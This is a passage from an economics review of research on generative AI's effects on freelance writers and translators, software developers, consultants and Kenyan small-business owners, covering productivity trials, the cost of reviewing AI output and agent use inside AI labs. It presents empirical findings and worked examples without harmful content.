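Siddiq and Zhang also ran two more direct tests. The first compared freelancers with strong and weak skill signals. Those with strong signals had been getting more contracts, and this gap narrowed by an extra 6.2 percent in the most exposed category, or 10.3 percent in the final year. The second compared the more expensive half of freelancers with the cheaper half. Demand shifted towards the cheaper half by an extra 7.9 percent in the final year, but there was no clear shift over the whole period after ChatGPT's release.

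These tests support commoditisation, but not conclusively. When Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among 102 job categories, changes in skill as large as the final year's appeared in 17 percent of shuffles, and changes in price as large as that year's appeared in 12 percent. Both appeared together in only 0.5 percent, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

Another weakness is that all the profiles come from March 2026, so the study explains hiring in 2021 partly by what people wrote about themselves five years later. A translator who started calling herself an editor of AI text in 2024 looks as if she had always been one. People who closed their accounts are missing, and they may have lost the most. The hourly rates also date from 2026, though they have a correlation of 0.85 with what the same people earned per hour before ChatGPT. Only reputation could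 be reconstructed for each quarter, which the researchers did from dated contracts and reviews.

The exposure scores cover only language models and rate graphic designers at zero. Designers therefore count as unaffected, although Hui and colleagues found that image generators reduced designers' work. If the comparison group was also losing work to AI, the study probably understates how much work writers and translators lost.

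### What companies bought instead

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, uses Ramp's records of card payments and bank transfers to study companies that buy freelance work. His sample is companies that paid a freelance marketplace, such as Upwork or Fiverr, in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

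The shift has continued since then. In *What the jobs report won't show*, Moretti (2026) gives shares of 0.10 percent for marketplaces and 5.98 percent for AI in the first quarter of 2026. By then, 58.5 percent of the companies that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely. Some would have stopped without AI, since companies often no longer need what they were buying four years earlier.

To connect the two trends, Stevens groups companies by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces just before ChatGPT. By late 2025, the most reliant group had cut that share by 15 percentage points relative to the least reliant group and raised its AI share by 0.8 points. Dividing the second estimate by the first, he reports about three cents of extra AI spending for each dollar cut from marketplaces. (The rounded figures give about five cents, which is closer to his other claim, that AI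 is 20 to 25 times cheaper.) In the next most reliant group, the ratio was 30 cents, although that estimate is significant only in the last quarter.

Neither ratio measures the saving on identical work, because the payment records don't show what the AI did. A company might have dropped some of the work, given it to its own staff, or hired a favourite freelancer directly. It might also have bought AI from Google or Microsoft, which Stevens leaves out.

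The largest cost missing from the three-cent figure may be that of checking the AI's work. In the earlier example, the worker cost 60 and the AI cost 30, of which only 5 was for running it. Payment records would show only the 5, or about eight cents for each dollar no longer spent on the worker. The full cost is 50 cents per dollar, and the AI's work is worth less than the worker's. The three-cent figure is therefore better evidence of a low purchase price than of a low total cost.

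### From help to replacement

Freelancers use AI as well as compete with it. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) presents a model in which the same workers benefit from AI at first and lose from it later. Better AI lowers a freelancer's cost of doing a job by doing some of the tasks for her. It also lowers the price clients will pay, because more of them can manage without her. How much work each freelancer gets depends on the gap between the highest price any client would pay and her cost.

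Suppose a job costs a freelancer 60 without AI, and her cost falls in proportion to the share of tasks AI can do. The highest price clients will pay starts at 100 and falls slowly at first, then faster as more clients learn to trust AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Clients' top price | Freelancer's cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 25% | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| 50% | 80 | 30 | 50 |
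| 75% | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The inflection point comes when the next small improvement satisfies

**fall in clients' top price = fall in freelancer's cost**

In this example, the turning point comes when AI can do 37.5 percent of the tasks. Freelancers gain work with each improvement in AI up to that point and lose work with each one after it. At 75 percent they are back where they started. At 100 percent they have half their original work and a quarter of their original profit, because profit depends on the square of the gap. The turning point depends on the assumption that the top price falls faster and faster. If it fell at a steady rate, freelancers would either gain or lose work throughout.

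Qiao and colleagues test the idea on a large freelance platform, comparing each occupation with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT hardly affected. Over the ten months of 2023 they studied, translators took 9 percent fewer jobs and earned 30 percent less, while web developers took 6 percent more jobs and earned 66 percent more. On this account, AI had already passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development.

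The earnings figures are less certain than the direction of change. Most freelancers have no new work in most months, so a percentage based on logarithms can change a lot when a few more people find a job. Building the comparison group differently gives a 15 percent fall for translators and a 23 percent rise for web developers. Photographers' jobs also rose by 24 percent relative to construction designers', the largest rise of any occupation in the study, and ChatGPT is very unlikely to be the reason. Demand for construction design was probably falling for unrelated reasons. If so, translators lost more than the study estimates, and web developers gained less.

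The study found occupations on both sides of the proposed inflection point, but none clearly crossed from gaining to losing. After OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, translators lost slightly more work, and web developers' position hardly changed. Freelancers in information security and financial planning gained after the first release and lost some ground after the second, but the later losses are statistically weak.

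### Routine and specialist translation

Translation appears as a single occupation in these results, but translators of instruction manuals and translators of contracts face quite different thresholds. A client who orders a translation usually can't read one of the two languages, so they would have to pay a translator to check the AI's version. For a manual, the client may skip the check and accept a few clumsy sentences. A mistake in a contract can cost far more than the translator's fee, so the client has good reason to keep paying a human translator. Literary translation is closer to top-reliant work, because a publisher may want a particular translator's style.

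There is little direct evidence that specialists have been safer. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites work by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand for writing, translation and similar work fell most sharply for short jobs. Short jobs are often routine, but a short job can also involve translating one difficult clause. Upwork has separate categories for general translation and for legal, medical and technical translation, but Siddiq and Zhang give all of these the same exposure score, so their main results can't distinguish between them. None of these studies reports results for literary translation.

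Qiao and colleagues made the closest comparison by skill and found the opposite. They divided translators by how many jobs they had taken before ChatGPT. The more experienced half lost about 14 percent of their jobs, compared with about 4 percent for the less experienced half. But the number of jobs someone has taken on a platform doesn't measure specialisation. A translator who has done a thousand product descriptions counts as highly experienced, even though a client might now give that work to AI.

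### Why a strong record didn't help

Commoditisation is one explanation for the losses among top freelancers. Hui and colleagues found that better freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices significantly after AI arrived, so they would have lost any clients who began to choose by price. The larger losses among writers with high hourly rates fit this explanation, as does the later shift towards cheaper freelancers that Siddiq and Zhang found.

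Successful freelancers may also have lost more because they had more work to begin with. Suppose one writer finds work in 50 percent of months and another in 5 percent, and each loses a fifth of that work to AI. The first now works in 40 percent of months and the second in 4 percent. A regression that includes the months without work shows a loss ten times as large for the first writer, although both lost the same proportion.

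Having more to lose probably explains some of the pattern, but not all of it. If it were the whole explanation, writers with many past jobs should have lost more than those with few, but Hui and colleagues found no clear difference. Qiao and colleagues did find that translators with more past jobs lost more. They found no such difference among web developers, even though busier developers should have had more to gain.

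A third possibility is that the best freelancers still do better work but clients find it harder to tell, because AI can write a polished profile or cover letter for anyone. Siddiq and Zhang argue that this can't explain everything, because education and past reviews, which are harder to fake, also became less important. But their loss of importance mostly reflects the fall in demand, so it doesn't rule this possibility out.

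Some of the best freelancers may have left their fields by choice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found that demand fell more than the supply of freelancers in the fields closest to what ChatGPT does, leaving more bidders for each job. They also found that freelancers moved into programming with ChatGPT's help, and that those with high ratings and high revenue per bid were most likely to do so. A good translator who takes up programming appears as a loss in translation data, even if she earns more than before.

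Commoditisation fits the most recent evidence better than the other explanations, especially the shift towards cheaper freelancers in 2025 and early 2026. In theory, weaker workers can gain from commoditisation, but they didn't here because total demand was also falling. Much of the pattern also fits the simpler argument about cost per unit, since 61 percent of the contracts in Siddiq and Zhang's sample had a fixed price, which is close to a piece rate.

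Data on repeat clients would help separate commoditisation from weaker signals, because a client who has already hired a writer knows how good she is. If top writers kept those clients but won fewer new ones, the problem would be that strangers can't recognise their quality. If the old clients left as well, they had probably decided the extra quality was no longer worth paying for. Siddiq and Zhang could not make this comparison because they had no data on demand from individual clients.

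## Software developers

AI now writes most of the code at some software companies, but the need to check that code limits how much of it they can use. Automatic tests catch many mistakes within seconds, which usually makes programs easier to check than translations and suggests that programming should be among the first skilled occupations to lose jobs to AI. However, a program can pass all its tests and still be hard for the next developer to understand or change.

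Most studies of developers count units of work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. A commit is a saved change with a short description. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project's main code, and other developers usually review it before anyone merges it. A release is a packaged version of the program for people to use.

### Newer developers gained from code completion

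In June 2022, GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, which suggested code as developers typed. Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer each gave a random group of developers access before the rest. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the three experiments, which covered 4,867 developers, and found that access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46 percent.

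Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. This resembles the levelling effect in customer support, although the difference in adoption may explain some of the difference in gains.

A trial at Google gave an early sign of a different pattern. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 of the company's engineers on a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21 percent, again with a wide margin of error. Engineers who spent more of their day on code were faster with AI. But time spent coding doesn't necessarily reflect experience, since a senior engineer may spend most of the day in meetings.

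Experienced developers were slower with AI in a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), included 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

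Like the best support agents at Alibaba, these developers evidently couldn't tell when to ignore the AI. The AI's work also looked better than it was. METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt similar work alone, and its code passed the project's own tests on 38 percent of the tasks. METR concluded that the test results overstated the agent's ability, because code that passes can still be unfit to merge if it lacks documentation, has too few tests of its own, or is too hard to read.

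The METR trial had only sixteen participants. In a much larger study, *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise code written with substantial help from AI, and applied it to more than 80 million contributions to open-source Python projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as gains that went mostly to experienced developers. The two findings may be compatible, because the METR participants worked on mature projects they already knew thoroughly, while an experienced developer choosing freely can use AI where she knows less, such as on a new project.

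### What agents changed

Coding agents do more of the job than code-completion tools do. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex can turn a written description of a task into a complete pull request. The developer's work shifts from writing code to giving instructions and judging the result.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said they held back some tasks for the same reason. (Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which can't have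 helped.)

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI saves her about 20 percent of her time overall. If she keeps the last task out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 5 percent.

In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported value of the work rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the first trial's participants had been.

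A study by He and colleagues provides better evidence on agents because it followed 802 developers doing ordinary paid work at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells a customer support platform to other businesses and does not limit its developers' use of AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months.

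Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. By April 2026, the estimated gain was 46 percent relative to colleagues who weren't using AI that month. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, so the study can't measure how much of it came from AI.

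The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures do not measure how useful the added code was.

| Group | Rise in monthly pull requests after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Engineers below senior level | 27% |
| Senior engineers | 42% |
| Staff engineers (the next grade up) | 39% |
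| Principal engineers (16 people) | 38% |
| Managers | 86% |
| Work in code repositories created since 2022 | 44% |
| Work in older repositories | 12% (not significant) |

The differences between the four engineering grades are small enough to be chance. Managers had written little code before, so a modest increase was large in percentage terms. At this company, agents neither narrowed the gap between junior and senior developers, as Copilot had, nor gave senior staff a clear advantage. The age of the code mattered more than the developer's grade, which is consistent with METR's first trial, where developers working on mature projects slowed down. The study can't show whether the strongest senior engineers gained more than the weakest, because job grades don't measure differences in skill within a grade.

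### More code, but not much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measure what happens to the extra code. They combine GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on their use of AI. They compare each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers in the same year who showed no sign of using AI might have been using it privately.

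Code completion raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. Releases rose by only 30 percent. The last column of the table shows how many developers could produce the original output if nothing else changed.

| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool | Developers needed for the original output |
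|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 6% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 26% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 36% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 67% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 77% |

A forecast based on commits would imply that the same work needs 64 percent fewer developers, compared with 23 percent fewer for a forecast based on releases. Releases are closer to what customers pay for, though they also vary in size and quality.

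Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak-link production, with people as the weak link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows it. The closer this number is to zero, the less extra code is worth without extra human work. We can see the effect in a simplified version with one stage of coding and one of review, both starting at 1:

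**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)**

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and any code beyond that adds almost nothing. Doubling both code and review doubles output.

Commits increased more for less active developers. This may not be evidence of levelling, because someone who rarely posts public code could be an expert whose employer keeps most of her work private.

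### Why review may favour experienced staff

At the company with the doubling target, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by handing review to AI, which covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 percent. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent.

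Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. This is only partly reassuring, because some faults take years to appear and people seldom undo a change just because it will be awkward to maintain.

Open-source projects face a similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI projects from 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for how much each contributor submits, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 78 percent reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Most also described low-effort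 AI submissions from newcomers as a burden.

Suppose a new developer spends five hours on a change and a senior colleague takes half an hour to review it. In a forty-hour week, the new developer makes eight changes, which need four hours of review. If an agent cuts her time per change to one hour, she makes forty changes, which need twenty hours of review. Reviewing the work of two such developers would take the senior colleague's whole week.

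Hiring a third person to produce changes would then add almost nothing, while hiring someone who can judge them would let the team ship more. The senior could also instruct the agent herself, and she would already know what the change was meant to do. The new developer's output has risen fivefold, yet the employer has less reason to keep her. A large gain from AI therefore doesn't make a worker safe, and it can even be a sign that the AI is doing most of her job. (Output studies can't show whether employers have acted on this by hiring fewer young developers, which is a question for payroll records.)

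Other studies that He and colleagues cite support parts of this argument. One finds that the ability to evaluate and debug AI's code remains concentrated among experienced developers, and another finds that maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Experienced staff may become more valuable but not enjoy the work much, because they spend more of the day reading code written by other people's agents.

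Their advantage lasts only as long as employers want human judgement. At the company with the doubling target, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after the increase, and most of the added human review was approval without comment. An employer satisfied with that level of review could let AI approve pull requests too.

### Agents in a frontier laboratory

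*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that use of OpenAI's agent Codex was nearly universal inside the company, and lower and more uneven at other organisations. By October 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). This conflicts with the simple theory, which predicts that a top-reliant firm will adopt AI late. OpenAI is close to being such a firm, because its income depends on improving its models and few people in the world know how to do that.

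OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may also have changed what they delegated, so the models may not have improved by that much.

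Success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, which means watching for problems while a model trains. It was only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent with a 25 percent success rate sounds useless, but it can still save time:

**time saved = success rate × time the task takes a person − time spent instructing and checking**

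If an agent succeeds at 46 percent of three-hour tasks, using it saves time when instructing it and checking its work takes less than 83 minutes per task. The limit rises to 142 minutes at a 79 percent success rate and falls to 45 minutes at 25 percent. These limits assume that the reviewer catches every failure and that failures do no harm. The 46 percent rate also helps to explain how people can use agents heavily and still keep their jobs, because a person still has to finish more than half of the tasks.

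Agents now also give researchers some of the help they used to get from each other. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), described falling traffic in an internal channel for technical questions. One team had stopped holding help sessions and was spending the time on other improvements. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

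The human advantage in ideas may also be shrinking. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped to produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

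Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has gone through much the same change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint there too. According to The Rundown AI, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

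This help seems to speed up the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the 80 percent figure.

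### A website firm and a research group

Firms that build routine websites are among the most median-reliant software businesses. Their customers want working pages, a contact form and perhaps an online shop. Most projects start with new code, where the company with the doubling target saw its largest gains. Customers can also check much of the result by looking at it.

No study seems to follow such a firm in comparable detail, so the order in which its work crosses the substitution threshold is partly guesswork. Standard pages and forms probably went first, then whole small sites. Payments and customer data should go later, because a customer can't see a security flaw and the damage may cost far more than the site. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is long enough to build many simple sites, and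 by then the customer may not need the firm at all.

In the research group, AI first took over monitoring, troubleshooting and much of the coding, while people still chose what to study. In both firms, AI therefore seems to replace ordinary work before top work. Besides their top work, the group's researchers wait for training runs, fix broken software and write routine code, and every hour they save on these tasks is worth a great deal. The simple theory wrongly treats all of the group's work as top work.

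In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $50,000 over 21 working days. The company with the doubling target spent an average of only $856 per developer on Claude Code in April. The two figures are six months apart, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Even so, a website firm would struggle to recover $50,000 a month from one developer's work, while a laboratory might recover it from one good idea. A top-reliant firm can therefore have reason to adopt AI before a median-reliant one.

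OpenAI is an imperfect test of this, however, because it makes the agents, can use them before its customers can, and employs people who know exactly how they work. A hedge fund or film studio that adopted AI equally early would be a better test.

### Heavy use and job losses

Scientific American cites a Google survey in which 90 percent of nearly 5,000 technology professionals used AI at work. AI use is too common to distinguish the firms that are replacing developers from those that aren't.

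In an OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents raise each person's output by about 67 percent. That is a large gain, but far less than 5.7 agent-days per researcher might suggest, and developers have misjudged the benefits of AI before. The trade was also hypothetical, and OpenAI was still hiring. It attributed part of a 77 percent increase in its safety and alignment work during 2026 to new staff.

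The company with the doubling target doesn't seem to have shrunk either. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times and pull requests per active developer 2.09 times, so the number of people contributing code must have grown by about half. Some of the new contributors were probably managers or others who had rarely contributed code before, so total staff may have grown less. Still, the company used AI to produce more code rather than the same amount with fewer people.

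Other firms can do the same only while somebody wants the extra software. Demirer and colleagues looked for such demand in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of the apps had almost no users. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where demand may be stronger. If it isn't, employers will eventually have more developers than they need, even if AI's success rates never improve.

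## Consultants and small-business owners

Consultants and small-business owners often have to judge AI's suggestions for themselves, because they can't test them quickly the way a developer can by running a program. A consultant who tells a client to close a factory may never learn whether that was right, and a shopkeeper who cuts her prices may wait months to find out whether profits rose. In work like this, AI can narrow or widen the differences in performance between people. Two experiments, one with consultants and one with small-business owners, help explain when each happens.

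### What GPT-4 did for consultants

For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large strategy consultancy. Each consultant first did a task without AI, to measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work with GPT-4, with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, or without AI. The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026), but its results are for a model from 2023.

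One part of the experiment consisted of 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well. The consultants, working for an imaginary shoe company, had to think up a shoe for a neglected market, describe its customers and write persuasive text about it. Compared with the control group, those with GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 percent higher.

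Scores rose by 43 percent among consultants in the lower half by initial skill and by 17 percent among those in the upper half. If the two halves had started at 4 and 5 points, they would have ended at 5.72 and 5.85. This is the same levelling effect as in customer support. However, the percentages compare consultants with their own earlier scores on a different task, so some of the lower half's larger gain may be recovery from a bad first attempt.

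The gain among the more skilled half of BCG's consultants matters more for replacement because, by Benzell and Myers's method, it implies that GPT-4 was probably better than many of them at these tasks. GPT-4 also made the consultants' ideas more alike, which is a problem for a firm that charges for original ones.

For the other part of the experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong brand, and consultants needed details from the interviews to find the right one. About 84 percent of consultants without AI chose correctly, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it, an average drop of 19 percentage points. Consultants who received the introduction to prompting did worse than those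 who got GPT-4 alone.

*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) attributes the failure to context that a model trained on text cannot reconstruct. But the consultants worked from the same written material, so the text contained the information they needed. A better model might have connected the interviews with the spreadsheet. The 19-point drop is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do now. It is better evidence of how people behave when a plausible answer is wrong, since many of these consultants would have reached the right answer without AI.

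The harm from such errors depends on how often these tasks come up and how much is lost with each mistake. Suppose AI adds 40 to the value of a task it does well. On a task it does badly, a right answer is worth 100 and a wrong one loses 100, so 19 more wrong answers in every hundred lower the average value of a task by 38. If consultants can't tell the two kinds of task apart, AI is still worth using until it does about half of the tasks badly. But if a wrong answer loses 1,000, the average loss rises to 209, and AI is no longer worth using once it does about one task in six badly.

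### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice on people whose own businesses it could affect. They recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The owners ran fast-food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés, and the median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

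The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the other 318 to receive a standard business training guide. Hardly anyone uses such guides, so the second group served as a control group that had also received something. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number for more detail on one. The researchers warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong and told them to think carefully before following it.

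Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys. The researchers combined these figures into one index and, as they had planned, split the owners at the median of their pre-experiment performance. The table gives the estimates from the 2024 working paper.

| Owners | Effect of AI access (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
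|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | No clear change |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The owners as a group showed no clear effect because losses in one half partly cancelled gains in the other. The study compares weak owners who had AI with weak owners who didn't, so luck in the earlier surveys can't explain the split, although luck might explain the one at BCG.

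The harm to weak owners is better established than the benefit to strong ones. After Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run, the weak owners' loss remained significant (p = 0.02), but the strong owners' gain did not (p = 0.09). The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, accordingly reports that weak owners did nearly 10 percent worse and that strong ones "may have benefited by over 15%". A summary for managers, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, leaves out the "may". (MIT has disowned a 2024 study of materials scientists that reported the largest gains from AI among the best researchers, so that study carries no weight.)

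### Did weak owners choose worse advice?

The proposed explanation is that strong and weak owners got similar advice but followed different parts of it. An owner with access received almost two dozen suggestions on average. Some of them, such as cutting prices, would suit one business but harm another.

Suppose an owner gets 24 suggestions whose effects on profit average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and follows the one that looks best. She gains about 10 percent on average if her judgement has a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, and nothing if it is no better than chance. She would end up worse off than without AI only if she chose worse than chance or the typical suggestion were harmful. Poor judgement alone therefore doesn't explain the weak owners' losses. The bad advice must have appealed to them for some reason, perhaps because it was easy to carry out.

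Otis and colleagues looked for the explanation in the owners' messages and their descriptions of what they had changed. Weak and strong owners were about equally likely to use the assistant, and the median number of messages was nine in one group and eight or nine in the other. A statistical model used to tell the two groups apart from their questions was right 49 percent of the time, slightly less often than always picking the larger group would have been. It did no better with the assistant's answers.

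The changes they made did differ. Strong owners with AI used about 20 percent more unusual words to describe their changes than strong owners without it, which suggests their changes were more specific. For example, one began renting out gaming accessories in his internet café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts. Weak owners with AI were 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than weak owners without it.

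However, discounts and advertising may not have been what hurt the weak owners. In the appendix to the published study, 41 percent of weak owners and 55 percent of strong owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they didn't have AI. AI raised the weak owners' figure to about 53 percent, close to that of strong owners without it. A discount that helps a busy shop can still hurt a struggling one, but the study doesn't measure how any particular discount affected profits.

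There are other reasons for caution. Only about one in ten strong owners with AI mentioned the assistant when describing their changes, although nobody had asked them to. Otis and colleagues had also planned seven measures of how AI might change a business, including management practices, time management and innovation, but found no significant effect on any of them after correcting for multiple tests. In another draft from February 2024, they used the same experiment to argue that weak owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but they later dropped this explanation.

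The random assignment provides good evidence that AI affected the two groups differently. The researchers' explanation for the difference is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. To test it directly, researchers could give every owner the same suggestions and randomly assign some owners an adviser to help them choose. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap.

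### Skill at using AI

A worker's past performance may not predict how much they gain from AI if the gains depend on judging its output. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. The students had three days to learn how large language models work and had to study for at least three hours a day. The researchers randomly assigned some to use only the free version of ChatGPT and the others to use anything except language models.

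In the exam that followed, students who had used ChatGPT scored an average of 56 percent, compared with 48 percent for the others. Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than those with low grades (p = 0.59), and prior knowledge of the subject made no clear difference either. Students who were good at prompting ChatGPT and at filtering and checking its answers gained more. Beginners benefited most, but only if they had these skills.

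Anand and Idan describe their measure of the skill inconsistently, which makes the result less convincing. In one place they list it among the things students assessed for themselves in a survey, and in another they write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. The subject of the exam also complicates the result, because people who are good at using language models probably find it easier to learn about them. The lack of a clear effect for grades doesn't mean grades made no difference, because the sample was small and the university had already selected its students partly by their grades.

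The most useful result for employers may be that beginners with ChatGPT scored higher when they also got a list of the topics to study and the order to study them in. Those given the list averaged 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for those without it, and their scores varied less. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The improvement from the list is only weakly significant, but it seemed to be largest for those who were worst at using AI. Anand and Idan also recommend short training sessions in prompting, but they did not test these, and BCG's introduction to prompting is a reason to doubt that they always work.

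### Who checks the answer

*Verified, not generated*, a King's College London paper by Dang and Nguyen (2026), offers a way to reconcile the experiments. They call the expertise people need to tell good AI output from bad before they can use it the "judgement burden". They argue that AI helps weak performers most when somebody else has already checked the output, and strong performers most when each user has to check it.

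Their own evidence comes from a first-year economics course. In one half of the course, students received podcasts, study guides and lists of common questions, all generated by AI and checked by a tutor. Compared with the other half of the course and with the previous year, marks rose by 2.3 out of 50. About three-quarters of that gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. But no students received unchecked versions, so the gain could have come from having extra material of any kind. Students may also have spent more revision time on the half of the course that had the extra material.

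The idea fits the earlier experiments fairly well. The support agents' assistant drew on the best agents' methods, and GPT-4's first answer was usually good on BCG's 18 tasks, so weak performers could safely accept most suggestions. BCG's trick question and the Kenyan owners' problems required people to reject some suggestions. The idea fits Alibaba's support agents less well. Strong agents' ratings seem to have fallen there, and they were hardly better than weak agents at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

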